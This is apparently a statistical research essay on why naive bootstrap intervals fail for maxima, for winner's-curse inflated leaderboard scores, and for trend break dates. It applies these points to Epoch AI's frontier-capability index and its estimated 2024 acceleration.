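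| 95% | Fourth largest | 0% | 87.5% |
| 99% | Sixth largest | 0% | 96.9% |

A nominal 95% interval misses the true limit 12.5% of the time, always by falling below it.

The naive bootstrap, which resamples n observations and takes the maximum each time, fails for an upper limit, but other resampling methods can give valid intervals. Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, constructed some for certain situations in which Bickel and Freedman's example had suggested that resampling could not work. Athreya and Fukuchi (1997), in *Confidence intervals for endpoints of a c.d.f. via bootstrap*, constructed others by bootstrapping a different statistic, under a mild condition on the tail of the distribution.

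### Why more data does not help

Each observation in an average of n values has a weight of 1/n, so as n grows, it matters less whether a resample includes any particular one. A maximum, however, depends on the top few observations no matter how many lie below them. The chance that a resample includes the top observation stays near 63%, whether n is 100 or a million, because each draw is less likely to pick it in a larger sample but there are proportionally more draws.

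As n grows, the gaps between the top observations shrink in proportion to 1/n, but so does the error in M. The few values that the bootstrap maximum usually takes therefore stay just as far apart relative to the error the bootstrap is supposed to measure.

The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population, and this assumption fails for the maximum. A large sample closely resembles its population overall, and near the upper limit their probabilities differ by only about 1/n. Over n draws, however, these differences add up to a substantial difference in the distribution of the maximum.

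The bootstrap estimate also does not converge to any single value, even a wrong one. *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Götze and van Zwet, 1997) showed this for the mirror-image case of a minimum. When θ = 1, the true chance that the scaled error exceeds 1 is 36.8% in a large sample. The bootstrap estimates this as the chance that a resample misses every observation within 1/n of the maximum. That chance is about e^(−(N+1)), where N is the number of other observations that close to the maximum, which varies between samples.

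The bootstrap gives 36.8% when N is 0, 13.5% when N is 1 and 5.0% when N is 2. These cases occur in about 37%, 37% and 18% of samples. Two analysts with a million observations each from the same population could therefore report 37% and 5%, and another million observations each would not bring their estimates closer together.

### Beyond the uniform distribution

Few real quantities are exactly uniform, but most of the result holds without that assumption. The percentile interval has zero coverage for every continuous distribution with an upper limit. Bickel and colleagues proved that the bootstrap is inconsistent for any distribution whose density is continuous and positive at the limit. *The Bootstrap* extends this proof to essentially any distribution on a bounded range, under some smoothness conditions.

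The coverage of the nominal 95% reflected interval depends on the distribution. It approaches 87.5% if the density is positive at the upper limit. If the density falls linearly to zero there, observations near the limit are rarer and the gap above M tends to be larger than the gaps below it. The interval then covers the limit only about 58% of the time, or 1 − (3/4)³.

The naive bootstrap also gets wrong how the maximum varies from one sample to the next when a distribution has no upper limit, such as the bell curve. Bickel and colleagues credit this result to Athreya and Fukuchi, among others. Fukuchi (1994), in the thesis *Bootstrapping extremes of random variables*, found that for independent data the bootstrap is consistent for extremes if and only if the resample size becomes negligible relative to the sample size n. The naive bootstrap draws n observations, so it never meets this condition.

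Economists have encountered the same problem with production frontiers. Data envelopment analysis estimates the most that can be produced from given inputs by drawing a boundary around the most productive firms. Simar and Wilson showed in 2011 that the naive bootstrap is inconsistent for these estimates, as Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) recount.

### Resampling the top of the ECI

The scores that Epoch AI used to date the 2024 acceleration illustrate the problem, although Epoch AI did not do this calculation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score of the 149 models, 153.99 (153.06 in the newer data from September 2026). Next are Gemini 3 Flash with 152.88, GPT-5.2 with 152.03 and GPT-5 Pro with 150.33.

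If an analyst draws 149 models with replacement, Gemini 3 Pro leads in 63% of the resamples, Gemini 3 Flash in 23% and GPT-5.2 in 9%. The 90% percentile interval for the top score therefore runs from 152.03 to 153.99, the observed maximum. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone reaches 158.38 because it allows for noise in the benchmark results.

The lower end of the resampling interval is less stable than it looks. A model ranked fourth or lower has the highest score in 4.8% of resamples, just under the 5% cutoff. In a run of 2,000 resamples, that share would reach 5% by chance about one time in three, and the lower end would then drop from 152.03 to 150.33. It cannot land between these values because no model has a score between them.

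The reflected interval runs from 153.99 to 155.95. If the models were independent draws from a uniform distribution, it would cover the upper limit 75% of the time. The real coverage could well be lower, because very few models come close to the best one.

### What happens to slopes

On any date, the best model in a resample comes from the original data, so the resampled running maximum can match the observed one but never exceed it. A typical resample includes about 11 of the 17 record-setting models. Three or four others become record-setters because the models that had beaten them are missing.

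A slope can still come out higher or lower than the observed one. For the six frontier points before the estimated break in April 2024, an ordinary straight-line fit gives a slope of 9.0 points a year. (Epoch AI's figure of 8.3 differs because its two segments have to meet.) If a resample omits the original GPT-4, the June 2023 version replaces it with a lower score at a later date, and the slope falls to 8.1. If it omits GPT-3.5 instead, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla become records, which lowers the early part of the frontier and raises the slope to 9.5.

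The percentile interval's zero coverage does not carry over to slopes. A fitted line depends on many records, so no single model determines the result, and the bootstrap estimates fall on both sides of the original. A smaller distortion remains because resampling lowers the frontier more at some dates than at others.

At the start of 2024, GPT-4 was 3.95 points ahead of the next model, and the average resampled frontier is 1.8 points below the observed one. At the end of 2025, the best models were closer together, and the average gap below the observed frontier is 0.6 points. So resampling makes the rise over those two years look 1.2 points larger on average, which is about 4% of the observed rise of 28.2 points.

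A more serious limitation is that the bootstrap can only resample models that companies released. If the training runs of 2023 had gone differently, some company might have released a model better than GPT-4 that summer. A resample can remove GPT-4 but cannot add a stronger model. The resulting spread in slopes therefore shows how much the estimate depends on particular released models, but it captures little of the uncertainty from records that might have occurred and did not. Any estimate of the underlying pace of progress should account for that uncertainty.

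This problem doesn't affect a bootstrap that draws 17 points from the 17 existing frontier points, because that procedure never takes a new maximum. Epoch AI may have used this procedure. METR's bootstrap also avoids the problem because it resamples tasks and keeps every model.

### Which maximum is the true one?

The bus timetable sets the longest possible wait, θ, whether or not the passenger ever waits that long. For AI models, the quantity corresponding to θ depends on the question being asked.

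The bootstrap's failure does no harm if the question is which released model had the highest score and the data include every contender, because there is no hidden limit to estimate. In that case, the interval from 152.03 to 153.99 would only describe what the top score might have been if Google had not released its best model.

A full list is hard to get. Epoch AI's 149 models do not include GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, within the period the list covers. In the newer data, GPT-5.2 Pro scores two points more than Gemini 3 Pro. The best model released in 2025 therefore scored higher than the maximum of any possible resample of the 149, and the naive interval would not have reflected this.

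Even the meaning of "released" varies within the data. Epoch AI labels three of the first four record-setters, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, as unreleased. Their developers published benchmark results but did not make the models available to the public. Every record from GPT-3.5 onwards belongs to a model that outsiders could use.

The failure matters most when the question is about the best model that exists anywhere, including unreleased models, or the best that anyone could have built by a given date. The observed maximum is then a lower bound, so the interval should extend above it, but a naive percentile interval never does. Someone who used that interval to judge how capable an unreleased model might be would conclude that it could not be more capable than the best public model.

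## What happens when the frontier is the best of many noisy scores?

Unreleased models can put the true frontier above anything in the data, but noisy scores can make the estimated frontier too high even when the list of models is complete. Each model's score is an estimate with some error, and the frontier takes the highest estimate at each date. That estimate is likely to have benefited from luck, so it tends to overshoot the true best. In contrast, the longest of the passenger's exactly timed waits always fell short of the true limit.

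### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose five models are equally capable and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of two points. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the five is 2.3 points too high on average. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study it in online experiments, where a company tries several versions of something and adopts the one with the best result, which then tends to do worse than the experiment suggested.

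For equally good models with independent, normally distributed errors, the bias depends only on the number of models and the standard error:

| Equally good models | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | Coverage of the winner's usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 28% |

The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With two models it still has the right coverage, but when it misses, the true score is nearly always below it. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) also found that coverage deteriorated as the number of candidates grew from two to 50.

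The bias shrinks when one model is clearly better. If the true scores of two models differ by one standard error, the higher measured score exceeds the better model's true score by 0.20 standard errors on average. With a gap of two standard errors, the average excess is 0.05.

Berman and colleagues point out that the model with the top score may not be the best one, so the bias depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If two models' true abilities differ by one standard error, the weaker one scores higher 24% of the time. On average, the top score overestimates the better model's ability, which is the level of the frontier, by 0.20 standard errors, and it overestimates the top-scoring model's own ability by 0.44.

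### Why the bootstrap misses part of the bias

Resampling each model's test results and taking the highest score each time fails to measure the winner's curse when models perform similarly. This happens even with only two models.

If model B's ability stays at 150 while model A's rises from 140 to 160, the higher of the two stays at 150 until A catches up, then rises with A. Its graph therefore has a corner where the models tie. Far from the corner, the error in the maximum is the better model's own error, which the bootstrap handles well. At the corner, it is the larger of the two models' errors, which is positive on average.

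To simulate the right case, the bootstrap needs a good estimate of the gap between the two models' true scores, measured in standard errors of a single score. The data estimate this gap poorly, because the difference between two independent scores has a standard error 1.41 times that of each score. When the models are truly tied, the observed gap still averages 1.13 standard errors, so the bootstrap simulates a case in which one model is ahead.

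More test tasks do not help, because they shrink the standard error but leave the gap uncertain by 1.41 of these smaller standard errors. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, prove this for rankings of institutions or genes. In their theorem, the bootstrap replaces the true gap with the true gap plus a random error that does not shrink relative to the standard error as data are added.

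For tied models with equal and independent errors, the bootstrap estimate of the winner's curse is on average √2 − 1, or 41%, of its true size, however many models there are. With ten models, subtracting this estimate from the top score would reduce the bias from 1.54 standard errors to 0.90. The share of resamples in which model A beats model B is also unreliable. If the two models are tied, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it is above 95% or below 5% one time in ten.

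The percentile interval does even worse than an interval that ignores the selection. The observed top score is already too high, and each resample adds noise and takes the maximum again, which pushes the top score higher still. The 95% percentile interval contains the true top level 88% of the time for two tied models, 31% for five, and 0.5% for ten. Epoch AI's intervals for the ECI trend leave out the noise in the scores. Resampling the benchmark results and recomputing the running maximum, the obvious way to include that noise, would introduce this error.

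The same flaw can also make intervals too wide. In *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews, 1997), Donald Andrews considers a true average that cannot be negative and is exactly zero. The natural estimate is the sample average or zero, whichever is higher, which has the same kind of corner. The bootstrap is inconsistent there, but its percentile intervals contain the true value more often than their stated confidence level implies. The argument became a standard reference as *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (Andrews, 2000).

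On the ECI, for example, GPT-5 has a score of 150 by definition, so when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, the frontier became 150 or GPT-5 Pro's score, whichever was higher. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 Pro, 148.01 to 152.54, implies a standard error of about 1.4 points. If GPT-5 Pro were no better than GPT-5, noise alone would raise the frontier by 0.55 points on average. In the December 2025 data, GPT-5 Pro raised it by 0.33 points.

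*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) gives a general rule for when the bootstrap works. If the errors in the scores are normally distributed in large samples, the bootstrap is consistent for a quantity calculated from the scores if and only if that quantity has no corner at the true values. One of the paper's examples is the maximum of two averages, A and B. If A is ahead, small changes in both averages change the maximum by A's change alone. If they are tied, the maximum changes by the larger of the two changes, which is not a linear rule, so the maximum has a corner there.

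Exact ties are rare, but the bootstrap can also mislead unless the gap between models is several standard errors wide, and leading models are often closer than that. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Flash was 1.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, whose score had a standard error of about two points. For any fixed gap, the bootstrap becomes correct as the tests grow, but at every sample size there are some true values for which its coverage is too low. Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, warn that methods of this type can be very misleading in finite samples.

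### What falling noise does to the ECI slope

A winner's curse of constant size would raise the whole frontier without changing its slope. But in the ECI, both the noise and the competition have changed over time. The 90% intervals for the first five frontier models, from Gopher to GPT-4, are 25 points wide on average, while those for o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro average about six points. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval spans 3.29 standard errors, so the standard error fell from about 7.6 points to 1.8.

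Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the frontier rose by 9.6 points a year. The table shows how the winner's curse would distort that figure, depending on how many equally good models were competing for the top at each end:

| Contenders in 2022 | Contenders in 2025 | Bias in 2022 (points) | Bias in 2025 (points) | Effect on slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
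| 2 | 2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.3 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |

Falling noise lowers the estimated slope, because noise inflates the early frontier more than the recent one. A growing number of contenders raises the slope, but the effect is much weaker. The field would have to grow from two equal contenders to more than 60 to cancel the fall in noise. The estimated slope is too steep only if the early leader had no close rivals.

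Noise also affects how many models have a realistic chance of getting the top score. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose 8.3 points a year before the 2024 break, so it took 11 months to rise by one standard error of the early scores. A model in 2022 was therefore competing closely with most of the strong models of the previous year. At the later rate of 15.5 points a year, the frontier rises by one standard error of recent scores in six weeks. Companies now release models more often, but each model stops being competitive sooner.

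These figures rest on the assumptions that the errors are independent, the true scores are close together, and the intervals reflect random error around the true value. The last assumption is doubtful for the early models. Gopher's interval extends 22 points below its score and only 5.5 above, which is far from the symmetry of a bell curve. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, but even the direction would reverse if the true leads of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over their rivals were as large as their measured leads.

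### Selecting a new winner at every date

If a trend line is fitted to models that were state of the art on release, the selection is repeated at every release, because each model is included only if it beat every earlier one. A model with a lucky score joins the frontier and raises the score that later models must beat.

The horizons from METR's first suite, which Epoch AI includes with its data, may contain an example of a lucky score setting the frontier. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, but OpenAI's next two versions, from January and April 2024, had horizons of 5.4 and 6.6 minutes. OpenAI may have made the model worse at these tasks, or the November result may have been lucky. Either way, the running maximum stayed at 8.6 minutes until Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it in June 2024.

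Repeated selection can even create a trend where there is none. If 149 equally good models came out one after another, and their scores had independent errors with the same standard error, the highest score so far would still rise. On average, 5.6 models would set a record and become frontier points, and the last record would be 2.6 standard errors too high. About three of the records would come from the first 11 models, because a record gets harder to beat as it rises. Noise alone therefore produces a frontier that climbs quickly and then levels off, which looks like a slowdown.

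The start of the ECI series is vulnerable to the winner's curse. Gopher was the first model in the data, so its place on the frontier involved no selection. When GPT-3.5 came out 14 weeks later, the frontier was the best of five models. With standard errors of about eight points, noise alone would have raised the running maximum by about nine points if all five models were equally good. It actually rose 14.6 points. The winner's curse may therefore have made the slope before the 2024 break look too steep, which would make the speed-up factor too small. This is evidence against the idea that noisy scores created the acceleration, but the size of the acceleration remains uncertain.

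### Shared tasks make the errors smaller

All these calculations treat the models' errors as independent, but models usually take the same tests and so share some of their errors. Because of these shared errors, METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more certain than the models' separate intervals suggest.

If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the winner's curse for tied models shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, the curse falls from 1.54 standard errors to 0.69. The correlation does not reduce the uncertainty in the level of the frontier, because the shared error affects the winner as much as the other models. A bootstrap can preserve the correlation by drawing one set of tasks and rescoring every model on it, although Hall and Miller found that resampling all candidates together can give unreliable rankings in some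 problems.

The protection is weaker for the ECI, which also compares models that never took the same test. Two models released in the same month probably share many benchmarks, whereas a model from 2022 and one from 2025 share few. If recent contenders share more of their errors than early ones did, the recent frontier is inflated even less relative to the early one, which lowers the measured slope further.

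### Intervals for a selected winner

Some methods correct the winner's score because it was chosen as the highest. Andrews and colleagues start from the fact that the winner's score had to beat the runner-up's. Suppose model A scores 154 and model B 152, with independent errors and a standard error of two points each. The usual 95% interval for A runs from 150.1 to 157.9.

If A had scored below 152, B would have won, so given that A won, its possible scores follow a bell curve with everything below 152 cut off. The conditional method's corrected estimate is 153.4, the true value of A that makes 154 the median of this truncated curve. The 95% interval runs from 146.1 to 157.9 and contains the true values for which a score of 154 would be unsurprising.

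*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes an equivalent check on the lower end. If A's true score were 146.1, it would have a 0.0042% chance of scoring 154 or more and a 0.17% chance of scoring 152 or more, as B did. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.5%, exactly the limit for a 95% interval, so 146.1 stays in the interval even though the first probability alone seems to rule it out. When the runner-up is close, A's lead is weak evidence, so the interval has to extend a long way down.

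The correction almost disappears when the winner stands out, as the results for a weaker runner-up show:

| Method | B scores 152 | B scores 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 150.1 to 157.9 | 150.1 to 157.9 |
| Conditional | 146.1 to 157.9 | 149.9 to 157.9 |
| Projection | 149.5 to 158.5 | 149.5 to 158.5 |
| Hybrid | 148.2 to 158.0 | 149.9 to 158.0 |

The projection method builds intervals wide enough to cover the true scores of all the candidates at once, so the winner's interval is valid whichever candidate wins. Its width doesn't depend on how close the scores were, so with ten candidates it would run from 148.4 to 159.6 even if A were far ahead.

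The hybrid method first computes a very wide projection interval, at the 99.5% level in this example, then applies the conditional method assuming the true score lies inside it. A small adjustment for the chance that this assumption is wrong keeps overall coverage at 95%. The hybrid interval can never be longer than the wide projection interval, while conditional intervals can become extremely long when the top scores are close. With 10 or 50 candidates, Andrews and colleagues found that hybrid intervals were typically shorter than ordinary projection intervals, regardless of the size of the winner's lead.

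Conditional intervals have the right coverage for each possible winner, while hybrid and projection intervals have it only on average over all possible winners. If a much weaker model wins by luck, its hybrid interval may well miss its true score. For a public leaderboard with several close contenders, the hybrid interval is probably still the better choice, because a conditional interval may be too wide to be informative.

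The correction can be large. When Andrews and colleagues applied it to an experiment on how offers to match donations affect charitable giving, the corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of the conventional interval.

The hybrid method needs normally distributed errors whose sizes and correlations are known or can be estimated. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also notes that the method's interval never quite matches the usual one, even when the winner stands out, though the difference in the example is tiny. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid method was stable but too cautious, and no method was best for every purpose. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that gives shorter intervals by adding a little randomness to the choice of winner,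 and names top-ranked models on leaderboards as a use for it.

Testers can avoid the bias more simply by choosing the top model on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. Splitting the existing tasks in half makes each standard error about 1.4 times as large, so new tasks are better if someone can pay for them.

Estimates for models just below the frontier have the opposite bias. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimates for low-ranked entries in a league table are too low, so the gap between the leaders and the rest tends to look larger than it is.

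These corrections deal with one ranking at a time, but a slope depends on a series of winners. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) treats several selections from the same data as a harder problem, because the analyst must correct both for the selection and for making many estimates at once. Correcting each of the 17 ECI frontier points separately would not give a valid interval for the line through them.

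## Why is the date of a break hard to bootstrap?

If the trend jumps at the break, the estimated date depends on the last model before the jump and the first one after it, so the naive bootstrap fails much as it does for a maximum. If only the slope changes, as in Epoch AI's fit, many points help determine the date, and the bootstrap can work. But it needs a clear change in slope and plenty of data, and Epoch AI has only 17 frontier points.

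### A jump without noise

Suppose every model released before some date scores exactly 130 and every later model scores exactly 140. If the last model to score 130 came out on 1 March and the first to score 140 on 20 April, the jump happened between those dates. Every date in that gap fits the data perfectly, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one.

Seijo and Sen (2011), in *Change-Point in Stochastic Design Regression and the Bootstrap*, estimate the break as the earliest of the best-fitting dates. Here that is 1 March, the latest release date before the jump, so the estimate is a maximum, like the passenger's longest wait, and never falls after the true date. About 63% of resamples give the same date, and none gives a later date that is still before the jump. The percentile interval therefore ends on 1 March and has zero coverage.

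Placing the break in the middle of the gap between the two neighbouring models is more sensible, because the interval then extends in both directions. However, about 40% of resamples include both models and so return exactly the same date, whereas the real error in the estimated date is almost never exactly zero.

The estimated break date is precise because the gap between consecutive models shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of models. Over the four years of Epoch AI's data, 17 evenly spaced models would be about 85 days apart, and 149 would be about ten days apart.

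### A jump with noise

Suppose the level jumps from 130 to 134 and each score has a standard error of two points. A model released after the jump will score below 132, closer to the old level than the new one, about 16% of the time.

To find the date, the analyst tries every candidate and adds up the squared distances between the scores and the two levels. If the candidate date moves later, past a model that scored y, the fit compares y with 130 instead of 134. The sum then changes by

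(y − 130)² − (y − 134)² = 8(y − 132).

If the first three models after the jump score 131, 135 and 133, moving the date past each in turn changes the sum by −8, +24 and +8. The sum is lowest just after the first model, so the estimate puts the jump one model too late. Moving the date earlier, past models from before the jump, works the same way.

The sum therefore follows a random path that climbs by an average of 16 per model in both directions from the true date. Its steps are unevenly spaced because release dates are. Statisticians call such a path a two-sided compound Poisson process, and for large n the error in the date is distributed like the location of the path's lowest point. With more data, the models are closer together in time, so the error still shrinks like 1/n. But the handful of models nearest the jump determines the estimate however large the dataset is.

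### Why the usual bootstraps fail for a jump

Repeating the whole study would give the models near the jump new dates and scores, but a resample reuses the old ones. If the first model after the jump scored 131 through bad luck, it appears with that score in 63% of the resamples, often more than once. The bootstrap therefore reflects the chance dates and scores of the models around one particular jump. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the estimated date still depends on the few models nearest the jump.

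Seijo and Sen studied the two standard ways to bootstrap a regression. One draws pairs of dates and scores with replacement, and the other keeps the dates, shuffles the distances between the scores and the fitted line, and adds them back to the line. They proved that, for both methods, the sum of squares that the bootstrap minimises does not converge to any distribution as the data grow. They did not fully prove that the resulting date also fails to converge, but for the first method they used a simulation to fill in the missing step.

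The error of a resampled date is the gap between the resampled date and the estimate plus the gap between the estimate and the true date. If the bootstrap were consistent, these two gaps would have the same distribution and be independent in large samples, so the resampled date's error would have twice the variance of the estimate's error. In a simulated jump of two standard errors, the same size as in the example above, the scaled error had a variance of 7.6 for the estimate and 64 for the resampled date, more than eight times as large.

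In their coverage results, nominal 95% intervals from resampled pairs contained the true date between 79% and 83% of the time, and coverage was no better with 500 observations than with 50. Intervals from shuffled distances contained it between 73% and 90% of the time. The usual bootstrap did give valid intervals for the levels on either side of the jump, which depend on all the observations.

The same failure occurs when the lines on either side of the jump slope, and in quite different kinds of data. Xu, Sen and Ying (2018), in *Bootstrapping a Change-Point Cox Model for Survival Data*, found it in a model of clinical trials where a treatment starts to work only after a delay. The estimated delay has an error of order 1/n, and the usual bootstraps are inconsistent for it. Both papers fix this with a smoothed bootstrap, which draws new values from an estimated curve instead of reusing the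 observed ones.

### Why a kink is easier

When a trend line bends without jumping, a small shift in the estimated date of the bend changes the fitted line only slightly. The bend is where two lines cross. The slopes and heights of those lines are a kind of average of the data, so the crossing point changes smoothly with the data as long as the slopes are clearly different.

The sum of squares for a bent line still has many corners, so the classical theory does not apply directly. Feder (1975), in *On Asymptotic Distribution Theory in Segmented Regression Problems*, replaced the problem with a smoother one that has the same answer in large samples, and recovered results close to the usual normal theory. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, also treats the estimated slopes and kink location as approximately normal, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A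 bootstrap normally works under these conditions.

Seijo and Sen's negative result is about a jump, whereas Epoch AI fits a line that has to stay connected, so the result does not by itself invalidate Epoch AI's interval for the break date.

Hansen found that the height of the fitted line is not normally distributed at a kink, because the line has a corner there, as with the maximum of two tied scores. An analyst who wants an interval for the frontier's level when progress accelerates therefore needs a special method, even if the interval for the date is sound.

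### Small changes in slope

A kink is easier to date when the line bends more sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI's slope rose by 7.1 points a year. If noise moves one of the two lines up by one point near the crossing, the crossing shifts by 1/7.1 of a year, or 51 days. If the slope had risen by only two points a year, the same error would shift it by six months. When Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons, it found an acceleration of 40%, compared with 85% for the ECI, so the date of that kink should be harder to estimate with the same amount of noise.

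Refitting Epoch AI's 17 frontier points with the kink fixed at other dates shows how gradually the fit gets worse:

| Date of the kink | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| No kink | 237 |
| 14 March 2023 | 216 |
| 19 September 2023 | 172 |
| 29 February 2024 | 141 |
| 8 April 2024 | 138 |
| 24 May 2024 | 141 |
| 12 September 2024 | 159 |
| 17 December 2024 | 181 |

The scores typically lie about three ECI points from the best-fitting line, so one typical score adds roughly ten to the sum of squared errors. Placing the break at any date from mid-January to mid-July 2024 gives a sum within about ten of the minimum. April is the best guess, but a little more noise in one score could have moved it by months.

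Epoch AI's interval also extends 388 days before the estimate of 8 April 2024 but only 133 days after it, whereas normally distributed errors would give two sides of about equal length. A kink at the early end, in March 2023, barely improves the fit to the actual points. The large-sample theory is evidently only approximate here, and so is the 90% coverage that depends on it.

### A fit that allows a jump when the truth is a kink

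An analyst who doesn't want to assume that the line stays connected can fit two separate lines. This is the right choice if the trend jumps, but Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017) showed in *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* that it makes the estimated break date much less precise if the trend has a kink.

The reason is how much the fit suffers when the date is wrong by some amount g:

- For a true jump, every model released between the true date and the wrong date is off by the full height of the jump. The number of such models is proportional to n·g, and so is the penalty.
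- For a true kink and a connected line, a wrong date shifts the later line up or down by an amount proportional to g. That affects a fixed share of all the data, so the penalty is proportional to n·g².
- For a true kink and two separate lines, each line can still be right almost everywhere. Only the models within g of the kink are off, and by at most g times the change in slope, so the penalty is proportional to n·g³.

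Noise can hide a penalty of a certain size, whatever n is. The date error is therefore the g at which the penalty reaches that size:

| True break | Fitted line | Date error shrinks like | With 100 times the data, it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Two separate lines | 1/n | 100 times smaller |
| Kink | One connected line | 1/n^(1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| Kink | Two separate lines | 1/n^(1/3) | 4.6 times smaller |

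Leaving out the true restriction that the two lines meet at the break changes the rate at which the estimated break date converges, whereas in most regressions leaving out a true restriction only makes an estimate somewhat less precise. Given Epoch AI's change in slope, two separate lines with the break three months too late would be off by at most 1.8 points for models released in those months, and by almost nothing for all the others.

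The slow rate also makes the bootstrap fail again. In *Inconsistency of Bootstrap*, Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010) studied an estimator whose error shrinks like one over the cube root of n, and concluded from theory and simulations that its ordinary bootstrap distribution has no limit.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by assuming a connected line, so its result depends on that assumption. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that researchers usually don't know in advance which kind of break is present. Hansen called testing for continuity a difficult problem and knew of no solution. A jump is at least conceivable for AI. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, raised the frontier by almost six points in December 2024, only three months after o1-mini had set the previous record. Hidalgo and colleagues test candidate dates one by one to build intervals that are valid for either kind of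 break.

### Few points, and not independent ones

All these rates describe what happens as the data grow, but the frontier has just 17 points. Estimating a kink also requires data on both sides of it, and only six of those points come before April 2024.

The theory also assumes that the errors around the true line average zero and do not depend on one another. Hansen's version allows some dependence between observations, but it requires that the errors cannot be predicted from the past. Frontier points break this rule because each one must, by definition, beat the last, and because the winner's curse pushes them up by an amount that changes over time.

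The noise also varies a lot. The first five of the 17 frontier points, from Gopher to GPT-4, account for more than three quarters of the total squared distance from the kinked line. GPT-3.5 lies 6.4 points above the line and Gopher 5.9 points below it, while most of the later models are within about two points. A procedure that treats the points as interchangeable will make the early slope look more certain than it is, and the later slope probably less certain.

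### Testing whether there is a break at all

An interval for the break date assumes that a break occurred. If progress followed a straight line throughout, the search would still return a best-fitting date and an interval around it, but neither would mean anything. *Estimation and Inference for Multi-Kink Quantile Regression* (2020) similarly argues that estimating a kink is worthwhile only if the kink exists, so testing for one should come first.

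Ordinary tests do not work for deciding whether a trend has a break. They compare a model with a simpler one in which an extra parameter takes a particular value, usually zero. Without a break, the change in slope is zero, but the break date has no true value. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explained that this makes the usual reference distributions wrong. Feder (1975), in *The Log Likelihood Ratio in Segmented Regression*, had already shown by example that fitting more segments than the data really have makes the estimates non-normal and invalidates the standard chi-squared test.

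The underlying difficulty is a form of the winner's curse. If an analyst tries 5,000 dates and keeps the best one, noise alone will make some date look good. A valid test has to compare the best fit with the best fits that noise produces after the same search. Andrews worked out the distribution of the best fit under noise alone for a wide class of models. The calculation is easy to get wrong. In a correction, Andrews (2003) reported that some of the original critical values for models with eight parameters were too small, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% could have an actual rate of 8.4%.

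For a kink, Hansen recommends a test based on a method from 1996. It uses the statistic

T = n(s₀ − s₁)/s₁,

where s₀ is the average squared distance from a straight line and s₁ is the average squared distance from the best kinked line. The procedure is:

1. Fit the straight line and keep each point's distance from it.
2. Multiply each distance by a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result is an artificial dataset with realistic noise and no kink.
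3. Fit a straight line and a kinked line to the artificial data, searching over all the candidate dates again, and compute T.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and find how often the artificial T is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

This method is also a bootstrap, but it avoids the problem with break dates because it simulates data with no break. It also preserves differences in noise between points because it multiplies each point's own distance. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, recommend a similar method because the standard critical values perform poorly when the noise varies or the explanatory variables change slowly.

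Hansen tests the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain level. In 218 years of American data, the best-fitting kink is at a debt of 43.8% of GDP, and T is 5.66. Noise alone produces a value that large 15% of the time, so the test does not reject a straight line. AIC, the criterion that Epoch AI relied on, would have favored the kink, because the improvement in fit is about 5.6 on the AIC scale and the penalty for the two extra parameters is only 4.

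Failing to detect a break doesn't prove that a trend is straight. In Hansen's simulations, a test with a 10% false alarm rate detected a slope change about as large as the estimated one only around 70% of the time.

### What Epoch AI's comparison supports

Epoch AI's kinked line fits better than the straight one by 9.2 on the scale that AIC and BIC share, before penalties. The penalty for its two extra parameters is 4 under AIC and 5.7 under BIC, so the kinked line scores better on both. But these penalties treat the break date as an ordinary parameter and do not account for the search for the best date. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, so it offers little protection in a sample this small. With Hansen's 218 observations it would have been 10.8, enough to reject the kink.

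Epoch AI did not publish a test that allows for the search, but its data make an approximate one possible. Hansen's T is about 12. If the 17 points had independent errors of equal size and April 2024 had been chosen in advance, noise alone would improve the fit this much 0.7% of the time. Allowing for a search over all the dates that Epoch AI considered raises that probability to at most about 4%, based on a geometric bound on the largest of many related statistics. The search therefore makes the evidence for a break up to about six times weaker but does not eliminate it.

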